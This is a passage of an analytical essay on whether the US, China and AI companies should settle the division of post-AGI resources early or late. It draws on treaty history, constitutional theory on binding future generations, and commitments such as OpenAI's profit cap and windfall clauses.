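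The ban is much harder to change than the treaty's silence on mining was. The protocol took effect in January 1998, and until 2048 the voting members can lift the ban only by unanimous consent. After that, any of them can call a conference, but an amendment needs ratification by three quarters of the voting members, including all 26 that had a vote in 1991. Binding rules on mining must also replace the ban. At the American government's insistence, any country may withdraw on two years' notice if a conference adopts an amendment and it hasn't taken effect within three years. The earliest anyone could leave this way is about 2053.

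The arrangement has lasted for more than sixty years, but it has never faced a severe test. Mining in Antarctica would be extremely expensive, so the countries that froze their claims gave up little. They might have behaved differently if one of them had discovered a cheap way to extract something all the others needed. After an intelligence explosion, other star systems may be easy to reach, and a promise to leave them alone might be a much greater sacrifice.

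### Satellite television: plan in 1977 or wait until 1983

Television satellites sit in a ring above the equator, where they match the Earth's rotation and appear to stand still. If two are close together and use the same frequencies, they interfere with each other. In the 1970s, countries without satellites feared that rich countries would fill the best positions before anyone else was ready. The US argued that a detailed plan would freeze a technology that was still changing quickly.

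At a conference in Geneva in January and February 1977, Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific adopted a plan that took effect in 1979 and was meant to last until at least 1994. It gave each country a position in the ring, a set of channels (usually five in Europe and Africa), an area for its beam to cover and a transmitter power. The Americas put off their plan until a separate conference in 1983.

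The 1977 delegates based their plan on the home receivers they expected people to own, with dishes 90 centimetres across. Weak receivers need strong signals, so the plan called for very powerful satellites that could carry only a few channels each. Receivers then improved faster than the delegates assumed. The American plan, delayed by only six years to 1983, set the signal strength at the edge of the coverage area 4 decibels lower, or about 60% less power.

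France and Germany built satellites to the 1977 plan, with no more than five channels and transmitters of more than 200 watts. In December 1988 a Luxembourg company launched Astra 1A, which had sixteen channels at 45 watts each and used frequencies outside the plan, meant for ordinary communications. With the new receivers, most viewers in its central area needed only a 60-centimetre dish. Britain's official service began in 1990, using satellites built to the plan. Its competitor, Sky, had been broadcasting from Astra since February 1989. The two merged in November 1990 on terms that kept Sky's system.

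Governments replaced the 1977 plan at a conference in Istanbul in 2000 with one designed for digital broadcasting. The new plan gave each country in Europe and Africa the equivalent of ten channels, and each country in Asia and the Pacific the equivalent of twelve.

The Americas' plan aged better. It gave the US eight positions with 32 channels each and included the links that carry programmes up to the satellites, which the other regions didn't plan until 1988. It also let countries operate interim systems that differed from the plan for up to ten years. When DirecTV began its American service in 1994, it used digital compression to fit several programmes into each planned channel, and soon offered more than 150 programmes.

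Waiting explains only part of this. The US is one large market with one regulator, while Europe had many small markets, each with its own national satellite project. Several American companies gave up on satellite television in the mid-1980s, so DirecTV also benefited from arriving late. The 1977 plan also gave poorer countries what they most wanted from it, orbital positions that might all have been taken if they had waited. When the delegates met in 2000, countries that had never launched anything still had their positions and exchanged them for better ones.

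The drafters of the 1977 plan made two decisions that they could have separated. Their decision to give every country a share has lasted almost fifty years, but the engineering they chose was out of date in about ten. The harm was modest because broadcasters could bypass the plan, as Astra did. A strictly enforced post-AGI agreement might not allow that, so a similar mistake would do much more harm.

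### Intelsat: interim terms with a date for replacing them

When governments negotiated over international communications satellites in 1964, only the US could build and launch them commercially. The negotiators didn't know how many telephone calls the satellites would carry, or even whether a few high satellites would work better than many low ones. European governments had another reason not to settle the terms for good. They hoped to develop their own satellites and rockets, and expected to bargain from a stronger position in a few years.

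The countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964. It created what became known as Intelsat, a jointly owned network in which investment and votes depended on each country's expected share of traffic. Comsat, an American company set up by Congress, held 61% and managed the system. As new members joined, its share could fall, but never below 50.6%. Comsat still needed the support of members who held at least another 12.5% to make the most important decisions.

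Article IX required the governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, after which all the members would hold a conference. The interim terms would stay in force until the new ones replaced them. That kept the network running during the talks, but it also let the US keep its majority for as long as the talks went on.

The conference opened in Washington in February 1969 and finished in May 1971. Countries began to sign the permanent agreement that August, and it took effect in February 1973, about three years later than the 1964 drafters had intended. It tied each member's share to its actual use of the network, capped any member's votes on the board at 40% of the total, and transferred management from Comsat to an international staff after six years.

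So the United States, the leading country, accepted less power than it had under the interim terms, though it could have blocked the change. Its strength was limited because an international telephone call needs a station at each end, so an American network without foreign partners would have been worth little. By 1971 there were nearly eighty members. The US also wanted one worldwide system and didn't want the Europeans to build a competitor. But it kept some leverage. When France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite, the US agreed on condition that they use the satellite only for experiments.

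This case is the most encouraging one for Moorhouse's idea of a twenty-year treaty, but the interim period worked well because the leader's advantage shrank. The European governments had signed for a short time because they expected to catch up. If they had expected to fall further behind, they would have wanted permanent terms in 1964.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, allowed members that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep such weapons and barred all other members from having them. In return, the five countries with weapons promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

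The US and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to be permanent, but many countries without nuclear weapons did not, and the bargaining was long and hard, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book. Those countries didn't know who else would join, whether the treaty would hold back their nuclear industries, or whether it would interfere with European integration. The two sides compromised on a 25-year term with reviews every five years. When the term ended, a majority of the members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

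The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in May 1995, without a vote. Koremenos attributes this to learning, since some of the early fears had proved groundless. But countries unhappy with the slow pace of disarmament also gave up the ability to threaten to let the treaty lapse. In exchange, they got a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles, neither of which could force the nuclear powers to do anything. Any member may still leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

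The 1995 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could decide only how long the treaty would last. The clause that required the conference did not let it change which countries could have nuclear weapons, so after 25 years of experience with that division, members had no easier way to revise it than when the treaty began.

### How far the cases carry over to AGI

All of these negotiations ended in a treaty, so they can't show how often ignorance prevents one. Koremenos's data have the same limitation, because they contain only agreements that states concluded and registered. She discusses this problem in an appendix to her book.

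The effect could be large. Suppose governments start a hundred negotiations, half over permanent terms and half over fixed ones, and 20% of the first half succeed and 60% of the second. Three quarters of the resulting treaties will have fixed terms, although the negotiators began with no preference. The higher success rate would be a reason to propose a fixed term to a reluctant partner, but it wouldn't show that fixed terms produce better treaties. Governments may also find a fixed term easier to accept because the treaty requires little of them.

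These treaties are well known partly because they lasted. A selection from the 1920s and 1930s would include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which fixed the ratio between the American, British and Japanese battleship fleets. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The biggest difference is that AGI might shift power further and faster than it shifted in these cases. Brazil lost about a fifth of its coffee quota over two decades, and the US lost its majority in Intelsat in less than one. There was almost nothing to win in Antarctica or on the seabed while the parties were learning. No member in any of the cases became able to take everything and ignore the rest, so the cases give little evidence about whether such a member would keep its word.

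The parties also had years to notice and repair their mistakes. If technology changed ten times faster than usual, the 27-month Intelsat conference would span more than 22 years' worth of new technology, and Moorhouse's twenty-year treaty would have to last through two centuries' worth. A review date that seems early could therefore come far too late. Tying the review to an event, such as the first AI system to pass a certain test, would account for the faster pace, but the seabed negotiators tied theirs to an event that still has not happened.

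## Constitutions and the binding of successors

In most of the treaty cases, governments could withdraw. Constitutions rarely expire, and they apply to people who weren't alive when they were written. A permanent division of the future between the US and China would be more like a constitution than a treaty on coffee quotas. Some theorists favour writing such rules early, before anyone knows what position they will hold under them. Others argue that no one has the right to make permanent rules for people who come later.

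### Choosing rules without knowing your place

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, imagined someone who judges a society as if they had an equal chance of being any of its members. If this judge chooses between gambles consistently, in the way expected utility theory requires, they will rank societies by average utility:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

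Harsanyi also proved a result that doesn't need imaginary ignorance. Suppose that every individual chooses between gambles consistently, that the judge does too, and that the judge is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The judge's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

This proof does not determine the weights. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that equal weights require a further assumption. Harsanyi thought that the equal chance of being anyone supplied this assumption.

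The average depends on assuming an equal chance of being anyone, which is a moral choice, since real people know roughly who they are. It also requires the judge to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and it works best when the same people exist under every rule. If one rule leads to ten billion people and another to ten trillion digital minds, it is unclear what an equal chance means.

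John Rawls described a thicker veil in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The people behind it don't know their class, talents, values or generation, and they can't estimate their odds of holding any position. Rawls argued that they would protect the worst position. Suppose one rule gives nine people a utility of 10 and a tenth person 1, while another gives all ten people 8. Harsanyi's judge prefers the unequal rule, which averages 9.1, but someone who considers only the worst position prefers the equal one. Rawls himself compared rights, income and other all-purpose goods, not utilities. Not knowing your place therefore doesn't determine what the rules should be.

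In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock replaced the imaginary judge with someone choosing a voting rule for hundreds of future decisions. That person can't tell how often they will be on the losing side, so they have to weigh the harm a majority could do them against the trouble of getting more people to agree. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that this veil of uncertainty grows thicker as rules become more general and last longer.

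That is an argument for permanence, but it depends on positions changing hands. Suppose the leading country has a 20% chance of swapping places with its rival in each decade. Today's leader then has an 80% chance of leading in ten years, 68% in twenty and 54% in fifty, so it can hardly tell which side a distant rule will favour. If whoever leads when AGI arrives stays ahead for good, a longer term raises the stakes without adding uncertainty about position, so each side has more reason to hold out for better terms, as Fearon showed.

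### How much the AI powers already know

In an appendix to the Forethought paper, Moorhouse compares early deals to choices made behind a veil of ignorance. He suggests that the more evenly the parties share their ignorance, the more their agreement will resemble one that maximises welfare. He acknowledges that the veil is only partial in practice.

Suppose both governments think the US has an 80% chance of winning. A judge with an equal chance of being either country would still divide the resources evenly. But if the countries split the surplus from Moorhouse's model equally, the US would get 5,789 of the 10,000 units. If they disliked risk only as much as the two farmers do, it would get about 8,000, the same share as its chance of winning. A partial veil therefore leads to nearly equal terms only when both sides strongly dislike risk.

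The veil also covers too few people. China has about 17% of the world's population and the US about 4%, so a judge who might be anyone would have about a 79% chance of living in neither country. If everyone valued resources logarithmically, this judge would divide them equally per person, and the two countries would together get about a fifth. Uncertainty gives the US a reason to be fair to China, because it might end up in China's position, but no such reason to be fair to Brazil.

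The record of real constitution-making is mixed. *Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) cites statistical work by Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt on the American convention of 1787 and the state ratifying conventions, which found some evidence that delegates voted for their own economic interests. In Taiwan in the 1990s, the opposition Democratic Progressive Party pushed for limits on the president because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. It won the presidency in 2000, and those limits hampered it. The party was uncertain about its future position, but it relied on a forecast instead of looking for a rule that would be fair to whoever won.

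Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) is more encouraging. It argues that parties unsure of winning the next election create strong courts as insurance in case they lose. Ginsburg compared Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia and found that courts gained more power where no single party controlled constitutional drafting. This is close to Moorhouse's argument for power-sharing, although a party that loses an election can usually compete in the next one.

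Some countries try to limit how much the drafters of a constitution can gain from the rules they write. Thailand barred the members of a drafting assembly from standing for parliament for two years after their work ended. Negotiators of a post-AGI agreement could accept a similar ban, but their countries would still know whether they were ahead in AI, and so which terms were likely to favor them.

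### Whether the living may bind their successors

Even perfectly fair drafters would be writing rules for people who had no say in them. Jefferson argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789) that one generation has no right to bind another. He took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, who may use it but don't own it outright, and that the dead have no rights over it.

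In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison summarised Jefferson's argument that no constitution, law or public debt should remain valid for longer than nineteen years. The argument holds that a living generation can bind only itself, by majority, and that most of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in nineteen years.

Madison thought the idea of renewing a government every nineteen years was a great one but doubted that it could work. He argued that such a government would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions, and risk a gap in which nobody had authority. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would lapse with them. People would fight over whether to restore the old rights, and property would lose value as the date approached. Moorhouse's worry that rivals will race for position before a treaty expires is a version of the same objection.

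Madison also objected on principle that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. If they benefit from improvements the dead made, they owe something in return. Borrowing to repel an invasion, for example, benefits people who are not yet born, so they can fairly inherit some of the debt. For Madison, inherited burdens are fair as long as they do not exceed the inherited benefits.

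A treaty that prevented a war over AI would probably pass Madison's test, because later generations would benefit from the peace. A permanent division of star systems is harder to defend on his terms. Nobody has improved those systems, so the living are not passing on anything they made. They could claim credit for the technology for reaching the stars, but that does not seem to entitle them to decide who owns the stars forever.

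Jefferson's term of nineteen years also depends on how quickly people die and new ones join. If medicine made people live for centuries, the generation that signed an agreement might remain a majority indefinitely. If digital minds with political rights doubled the number of citizens every year, the signatories would lose their majority after a year. A modern version of Jefferson's rule might have to end an agreement once enough new people had joined, rather than after a fixed number of years.

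Madison's own solution was to treat people who live under a constitution without objecting as having tacitly consented to it. He thought society could hardly exist without tacit consent, because even majority rule rests on an earlier agreement to let the majority decide, and newcomers never voted on that agreement. But silence is evidence of consent only if people can object and their objections can change something.

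### Ulysses and the majority

Another defence of binding rules compares a nation to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. Jon Elster made the story a standard model of self-binding. His *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) describes how many writers have seen constitutions as a nation's protection against its own predictable lapses. Elster himself had come to think that constitution-makers mostly try to bind other people.

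In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Stephen Holmes argued that inherited rules can also give people power. A large group can't decide anything until it has a procedure for deciding, and it can't get much done if it has to argue about the procedure every time.

Jeremy Waldron replied in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) that a majority binding its successors is not like one person binding himself. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009) sets out the main differences. Ulysses knows that he is thinking clearly now and won't be later, whereas the drafters of a constitution and a later legislature may disagree in good faith, and there is no reason to treat the drafters' opinion as the nation's true opinion and the legislature's as madness. If the danger is a brief panic, a compulsory delay would deal with it and still let the majority decide. And while Ulysses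 gave his crew exact orders, constitutions contain abstract principles, which judges have to use their own judgement to apply.

Kis accepts these differences but not Waldron's conclusion. Members of parliament also disagree with the voters and use their own judgement, yet Waldron thinks a people can govern itself through a parliament. Kis argues that rational people may commit themselves to a procedure because it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions, even if they don't expect to go mad.

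The comparison with Ulysses may be backwards in the US-China case. People who want to wait expect later governments to be wiser, so in their view an early agreement would have a confused Ulysses tie a clear-headed one to the mast. However, an agreement between rivals is also a promise to someone who gave something in return. If the US wins, its citizens will have been protected against losing, so it is fair to ask them to give China the share it was promised. This argument justifies binding successors to the loser's share, but not to a clause that fixes, for example, which digital minds may vote, since neither country would need such a clause to insure the other.

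### People who are absent from the bargain

Moorhouse argues for early deals in general on the grounds that they improve every party's prospects and hurt nobody else. Whether a division between two powers hurts anyone else depends on what would have happened without it. If one power was certain to take everything, outsiders lose nothing when two powers share it. But suppose there was a 30% chance that the race would have no winner and that the rest of the world would then get 60% of the resources. An agreement giving the two powers everything would reduce outsiders' expected share from 18% to zero, even though both signatories would prefer it to racing.

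The position of smaller states is the most familiar. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. A US-China division of space could formally respect this rule, because it would require nothing of Brazil. But if the two powers occupied every star system within reach, Brazil would have nothing left to claim. Smaller states can at least protest, form alliances and ask to join the talks.

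Future people can't do any of that. The most anyone can do for them is ask what they would accept, which leads back to Rawls's veil of ignorance. The parties behind the veil don't know which generation they belong to, so they have a reason not to use up or give away what later generations will need. Real negotiators lack that reason because they know which generation they belong to.

Digital minds raise a further problem, because the parties to an agreement might design them. A developer could build minds that approve of the agreement and so never object to it. Under Madison's test of tacit consent, their silence would count as acceptance, even though the people who benefit from the agreement had arranged that silence. It is uncertain whether such minds would have interests that matter, but anyone writing a permanent rule would have to assume an answer.

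Kis requires a self-governing community to treat each member with equal concern and respect. People whom it systematically mistreats are its subjects rather than its partners. This condition concerns how the rules treat people, so unanimous approval by today's citizens wouldn't satisfy it. Waldron made the related point that a people could vote for undemocratic policies without making them democratic. González-Ricoy (2013) tries to answer this point in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*.

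Rothwell, in *Ulysses Rebound* (2025), disputes the assumption, shared by both sides of this debate, that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If Rothwell is right, an agreement might bind people who played no part in making it. But someone would still have to show that its terms were good enough to deserve their obedience.

### How long constitutions last

Drafters usually fail to bind their successors, however firmly they try. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. By the end of that period, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. They estimate that half of all constitutions are gone by age 18 and only 19% reach age 50. About 7% last less than two years.

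*The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a 2009 book by Elkins and colleagues, estimates that half of national constitutions die within nineteen years. This matches Jefferson's figure, which they note he calculated from actuarial tables. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The overall average has also fallen, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since.

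Elkins and his co-authors think the main danger comes from leaders who want more power than the constitution allows, especially during a war or another crisis. Citizens and officials can resist such a leader only if enough of them act together, and a written text helps by giving them a shared standard of what counts as a violation. In their statistical model, three features of a constitution lengthen its life:

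- **Flexibility.** A constitution that is easier than average to amend (by one standard deviation) has a 70% chance of reaching 50, against 13% for one that is harder than average by the same amount.
- **Inclusion.** Public ratification lengthens a constitution's life in democracies but not in autocracies, where a referendum confers little real legitimacy.
- **Specificity.** Longer texts last slightly longer, although the researchers had expected detail to make a constitution less adaptable.

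The effect of flexibility is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers count a change as an amendment if it follows the constitution's own procedure and as a replacement if it doesn't. South Korea has thoroughly rewritten its constitution several times by amendment, and these rewrites don't count as replacements. But most amendments change little. When the researchers compared constitutions on 92 features, the texts before and after a year of amendments had a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation between a replaced constitution and its successor was 0.53.

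The US Constitution has lasted since 1789 with little of any of these features. Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 and smoked until she was 117. Norway's constitution, from 1814, fits their theory better. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton credit its survival mostly to how easy it is to change. An amendment must be proposed soon after one election, and parliament can vote on it only after the next. This resembles Waldron's idea of a compulsory delay, since it gives a panic time to pass but leaves the decision with a later parliament.

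A treaty between two powers can't be this flexible if every change needs both countries' consent. Constitutions have often been short-lived, which has been a crude safeguard against bad ones. Permanent enforcement by AI would remove that safeguard.

### Binding for twenty years, forever, or until the next draft

#### The United States

The US Constitution, drafted in 1787, barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808 and barred any amendment of that clause until then. In return, Southern delegates accepted that Congress could regulate trade between the states by a simple majority. Some historians think the delegates expected the population to grow in the southwest, giving the South enough votes to protect itself once the clause expired. As Ginsburg and Dixon explain, the population grew in the northwest instead, and the bargain turned out badly for the South.

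Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. The time limit let a later majority correct a terrible rule without winning a constitutional amendment. But in the meantime ships brought in tens of thousands more captives, and slavery continued until the Civil War. The clause suited the delegates who made the bargain, but the people it harmed most had no representative at the convention.

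Article V of the US Constitution says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, and it puts no time limit on this rule. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. By 2020 California had nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, and each still had two senators. A small state has no reason to give up this advantage, so the rule is hard to change. A permanent half-and-half treaty would have the same effect if one country's population, or its number of digital minds, grew much faster than the other's.

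#### Germany

Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 Basic Law puts some principles beyond amendment. No majority may abolish the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters remembered 1933, when parliament, by the two-thirds vote the constitution required, gave Hitler's government the power to legislate alone. The article is about as close as a real constitution comes to a people binding itself in advance against a temptation it foresees.

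Two thirds of both houses can change almost everything else, and they have amended the Basic Law more than sixty times. The permanent principles are so abstract that someone has to decide what they require. In 1970 the Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without review by the ordinary courts. Three of the eight judges thought it violated the principles that Article 79(3) protects. This is what Waldron meant by judges using their own judgement. An AI enforcing a treaty would face the same kind of question.

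The drafters also called the Basic Law provisional, and Article 146 says it lapses when the German people freely adopt a constitution. The drafters came from the western zones of occupied Germany, so East Germans had no part in writing the Basic Law. In 1990 the East Germans' elected parliament voted to join the existing system instead of waiting for a new constitution. They at least had a choice, which digital minds or future people might not get.

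#### South Africa

In 1993, South Africa's negotiators had no mandate to write a permanent constitution, because most of the population had never voted in a national election. But the governing National Party, which represented mainly white voters, was unwilling to let a newly elected majority write whatever constitution it liked.

The two sides agreed on an interim constitution containing 34 principles, including regular elections, an independent judiciary and some power for the provinces. An elected assembly would write the final text within two years and adopt it by a two-thirds majority. A new Constitutional Court would then check it against the principles. The interim text also guaranteed the larger parties places in a coalition government for five years.

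The African National Congress won about 63% of the vote in April 1994, just short of two thirds. The assembly adopted a text in May 1996, but in September the court refused to certify it, partly because it gave the provinces too little power and made the bill of rights too easy to amend. The assembly revised the text, and the court certified the new version in December. The 34 principles had bound the assembly, but they had no legal force after certification, so they did not bind the parliaments that would later amend the constitution.

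South Africa's negotiators had hardly any veil of uncertainty, because everyone expected the African National Congress (ANC) to win the election. The agreement held because each side needed the other. The National Party controlled the army and the civil service, and its opponents could make the country ungovernable. After it won, the ANC also accepted a ruling against it from a court it could have tried to defy. An early agreement can therefore work even when both sides know who will be stronger, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might not need its rival's cooperation the way the ANC did.

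### Leaving questions to later legislators

Drafters can also name a subject in a constitution and leave the rules on it to ordinary legislation. Ginsburg and Dixon searched 981 constitutions for such clauses on 120 subjects and found at least one in 59% of the constitutions. The most common subjects included citizenship, the right to vote, and legislators' pay.

Ginsburg and Dixon argue that leaving some constitutional questions to later legislatures reduces both decision costs, the time and conflict involved in reaching agreement, and error costs, the harm from settling something before anyone knows enough. South Africa's final constitution, for example, required the state to widen access to land but left the method to parliament. Officials could then change the grant scheme as they learned which kinds of farming were working. In Ginsburg and Dixon's model, each additional clause of this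 kind is associated with a roughly 5% lower risk that the constitution will end, though countries with reliable legislatures may be more willing to leave decisions to them.

Deferring decisions can also fail. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution left the rules for political parties to a later law that never passed, which contributed to deadlock and then to a coup nine years later. Brazil's 1988 constitution needed 314 new laws by one count, but its divided congress left many questions open or let the president and the courts settle them. Iraq's drafters postponed deciding how to share oil revenue, and the national parliament still hadn't passed an oil law when Ginsburg and Dixon were writing in 2011. The Kurdish region had meanwhile claimed the right to pass its own.

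Setting a date for review doesn't always help. Iraq's constitution gave a review committee four months to propose amendments, but forming the committee took nearly a year, and the original disputes were as bitter as ever. If a review comes late, interest in the dispute may have faded. Canadians argued fiercely in 1982 over a clause that lets legislatures override some rights, but a 2006 proposal to stop the federal government from using it attracted little support. Brazil held its promised vote on the presidential system after five years. Voters kept the system, but the promise of a vote had helped the system's opponents accept the constitution.

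The drafters of Australia's constitution avoided the risk of a gap by writing temporary rules for federal elections, which would apply until parliament passed its own. Parliament replaced some of these rules within about a year and others only after seventeen years, and the delay did no practical harm.

If a post-AGI agreement left the ownership of other star systems to be decided later, it would need a temporary rule of this kind, such as the pact against launching probes that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. It would also have to specify who would decide. Australia could leave such decisions to a parliament that its voters would elect, but no such body exists for the US and China, let alone for everyone else with a stake in the outcome.

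## What has already been promised about AGI, and whether it held

AI companies and governments have made promises about advanced AI since at least 2019 and have already changed several of them. These cases show what happens to early promises as the technology gets closer and the sums of money grow. They can't show what the winner of a race to AGI would do, because no promise has yet been tested after AGI.

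Parties may break a promise because they have learned something, because they now want something different, or because nobody can make them keep it. If they learned something, they might have done better to wait before promising. If their interests changed, as in the commitment problem, waiting would not have helped, but firmer terms might have. The lack of an enforcer usually makes a promise easier to break without explaining why anyone wanted to break it.

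### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and announced that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. It expected to set lower limits for later investors. Everything above the limits would belong to the nonprofit.

In 2019 OpenAI didn't know how much money AGI would take, or how many companies would try to build it. It expected to need billions of dollars. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that it needed hundreds of billions and might eventually need trillions. He also wrote that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many. That October, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and a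 right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the investors' limits added up to $1 trillion. Leaving out the right to extra shares, the nonprofit would get:

| Total value to be shared | Under the cap | With a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
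| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

Holding shares leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI turns out to be merely a very large company, but much worse off in the outcomes for which OpenAI designed the cap.

Altman explains the removal of the profit cap by pointing to the number of rivals OpenAI now has. But if competition keeps any one company from earning extreme profits, the cap will rarely apply and will cost little to keep. Investors' interests explain the change better. For example, a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

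OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can go to court to protect a charity's assets. The same officials let OpenAI remove its cap on investors' profits in return for giving the nonprofit shares. The public kept part of what it had been promised because these officials had the power to sue, but which part depended on what they chose to insist on.

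### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a promise of this kind that any AI company could sign. The company would have to donate part of its profits if they ever reached an extreme level, such as 1% of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. They argue that directors of American companies could lawfully agree to this because such profits are unlikely, so the promise costs little on average. Signing might also win goodwill from employees, customers and governments.

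This argument weakens as AGI approaches because the promise, like Moorhouse's insurance, is cheapest when a payout seems unlikely. Suppose a clause takes 20% of annual profits above $1 trillion, and a company would make $2 trillion a year if it succeeded. When success has a 1% chance, the clause costs the company $2 billion a year on average. When success has a 50% chance, it costs $100 billion, and directors will find it much harder to defend to shareholders.

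#### Why companies might join

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack ask whether joining a windfall clause would be in a company's own interest. They adapt a model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. The probability of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's level of safety.

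In this model, winning safely is worth 1 to a company, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0. A higher e means that companies mind losing to a rival more. If everyone knows who is ahead, and the leader's capability exceeds the next company's by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore compromises on safety only when its lead is smaller than e.

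Now suppose that the winner must donate a share τ of the prize, and that each donated dollar is worth 1 − d as much to every company as a dollar the winner keeps for itself. The companies then race as if e had fallen to

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If they pledge the whole prize, this falls to zero. They have nothing left to race for, so they build the technology safely.

In the model's standard case, there are two companies, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and e is 0.5. By the model's formulas, the race has about a 23% chance of ending in disaster, and each company can expect a payoff of about 0.58. If both pledge everything, the danger disappears and each gets 1 − d, so both should join if a donated dollar is worth at least 58 cents to them. With five companies, the chance of disaster rises to about 45%, and the threshold falls to 33 cents. Bova and colleagues find more generally that companies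 gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous.

Even 33 cents is a lot to ask of investors. If the companies don't care about the causes that receive the money, so that d is 1, any partial pledge shrinks the winner's prize and the loser's consolation in the same proportion, so they race as recklessly as before. The clause makes the race safer only if companies at least slightly prefer the money going to charity over it going to a rival.

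#### Whether the leader would stay

Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to leave an early clause after learning who is ahead, although the leader would want to weaken it. But their formulas imply that the leader can often gain by leaving if the clause pledges the whole prize. Suppose a donated dollar is worth 60 cents. The leader gets 0.6 by staying. If it leaves and the clause collapses, its payoff equals its safety level, which is above 0.6 whenever its lead is larger than 0.3. That happens about 72% of the time in the standard case with two companies, and about 44% of the time with five.

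Bova and his co-authors' more hopeful result depends on companies writing the clauses once they know who is leading, because a smaller pledge can then be enough. For instance, if the leader is ahead by 0.25, a pledge of 62.5% makes the race safe. The leader then gets 0.75, compared with 0.6 under the full pledge and 0.5 with no clause. That is an argument for letting the parties revise the share. But a leader far enough ahead to be safe anyway gains nothing from any clause, and once a winner has its profits, all it has left to do is pay. Bova and his co-authors also acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

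One suggestion is that a windfall clause should take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that no company gives up profits alone, but a single refusal would then defeat it. No leading AI developer is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI's profit cap was the nearest thing to one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but these personal promises don't bind the other shareholders.

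### Microsoft, OpenAI and the meaning of AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. Its licence covered only technology that came before AGI, which OpenAI defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board alone would decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft would have no right to it despite having helped to fund it.

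Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft knew when AGI would arrive or how anyone would recognise it. A decision by OpenAI's board that it had arrived would also cost Microsoft a great deal of money and help OpenAI, so Microsoft would find it hard to trust. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had privately agreed on another test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Courts and accountants can verify a profit figure, but it measures commercial success, and a company could reach it with systems far short of AGI.

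OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in October 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft part of its revenue until then. Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, with safety conditions. Microsoft also received about 27% of the restructured company, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

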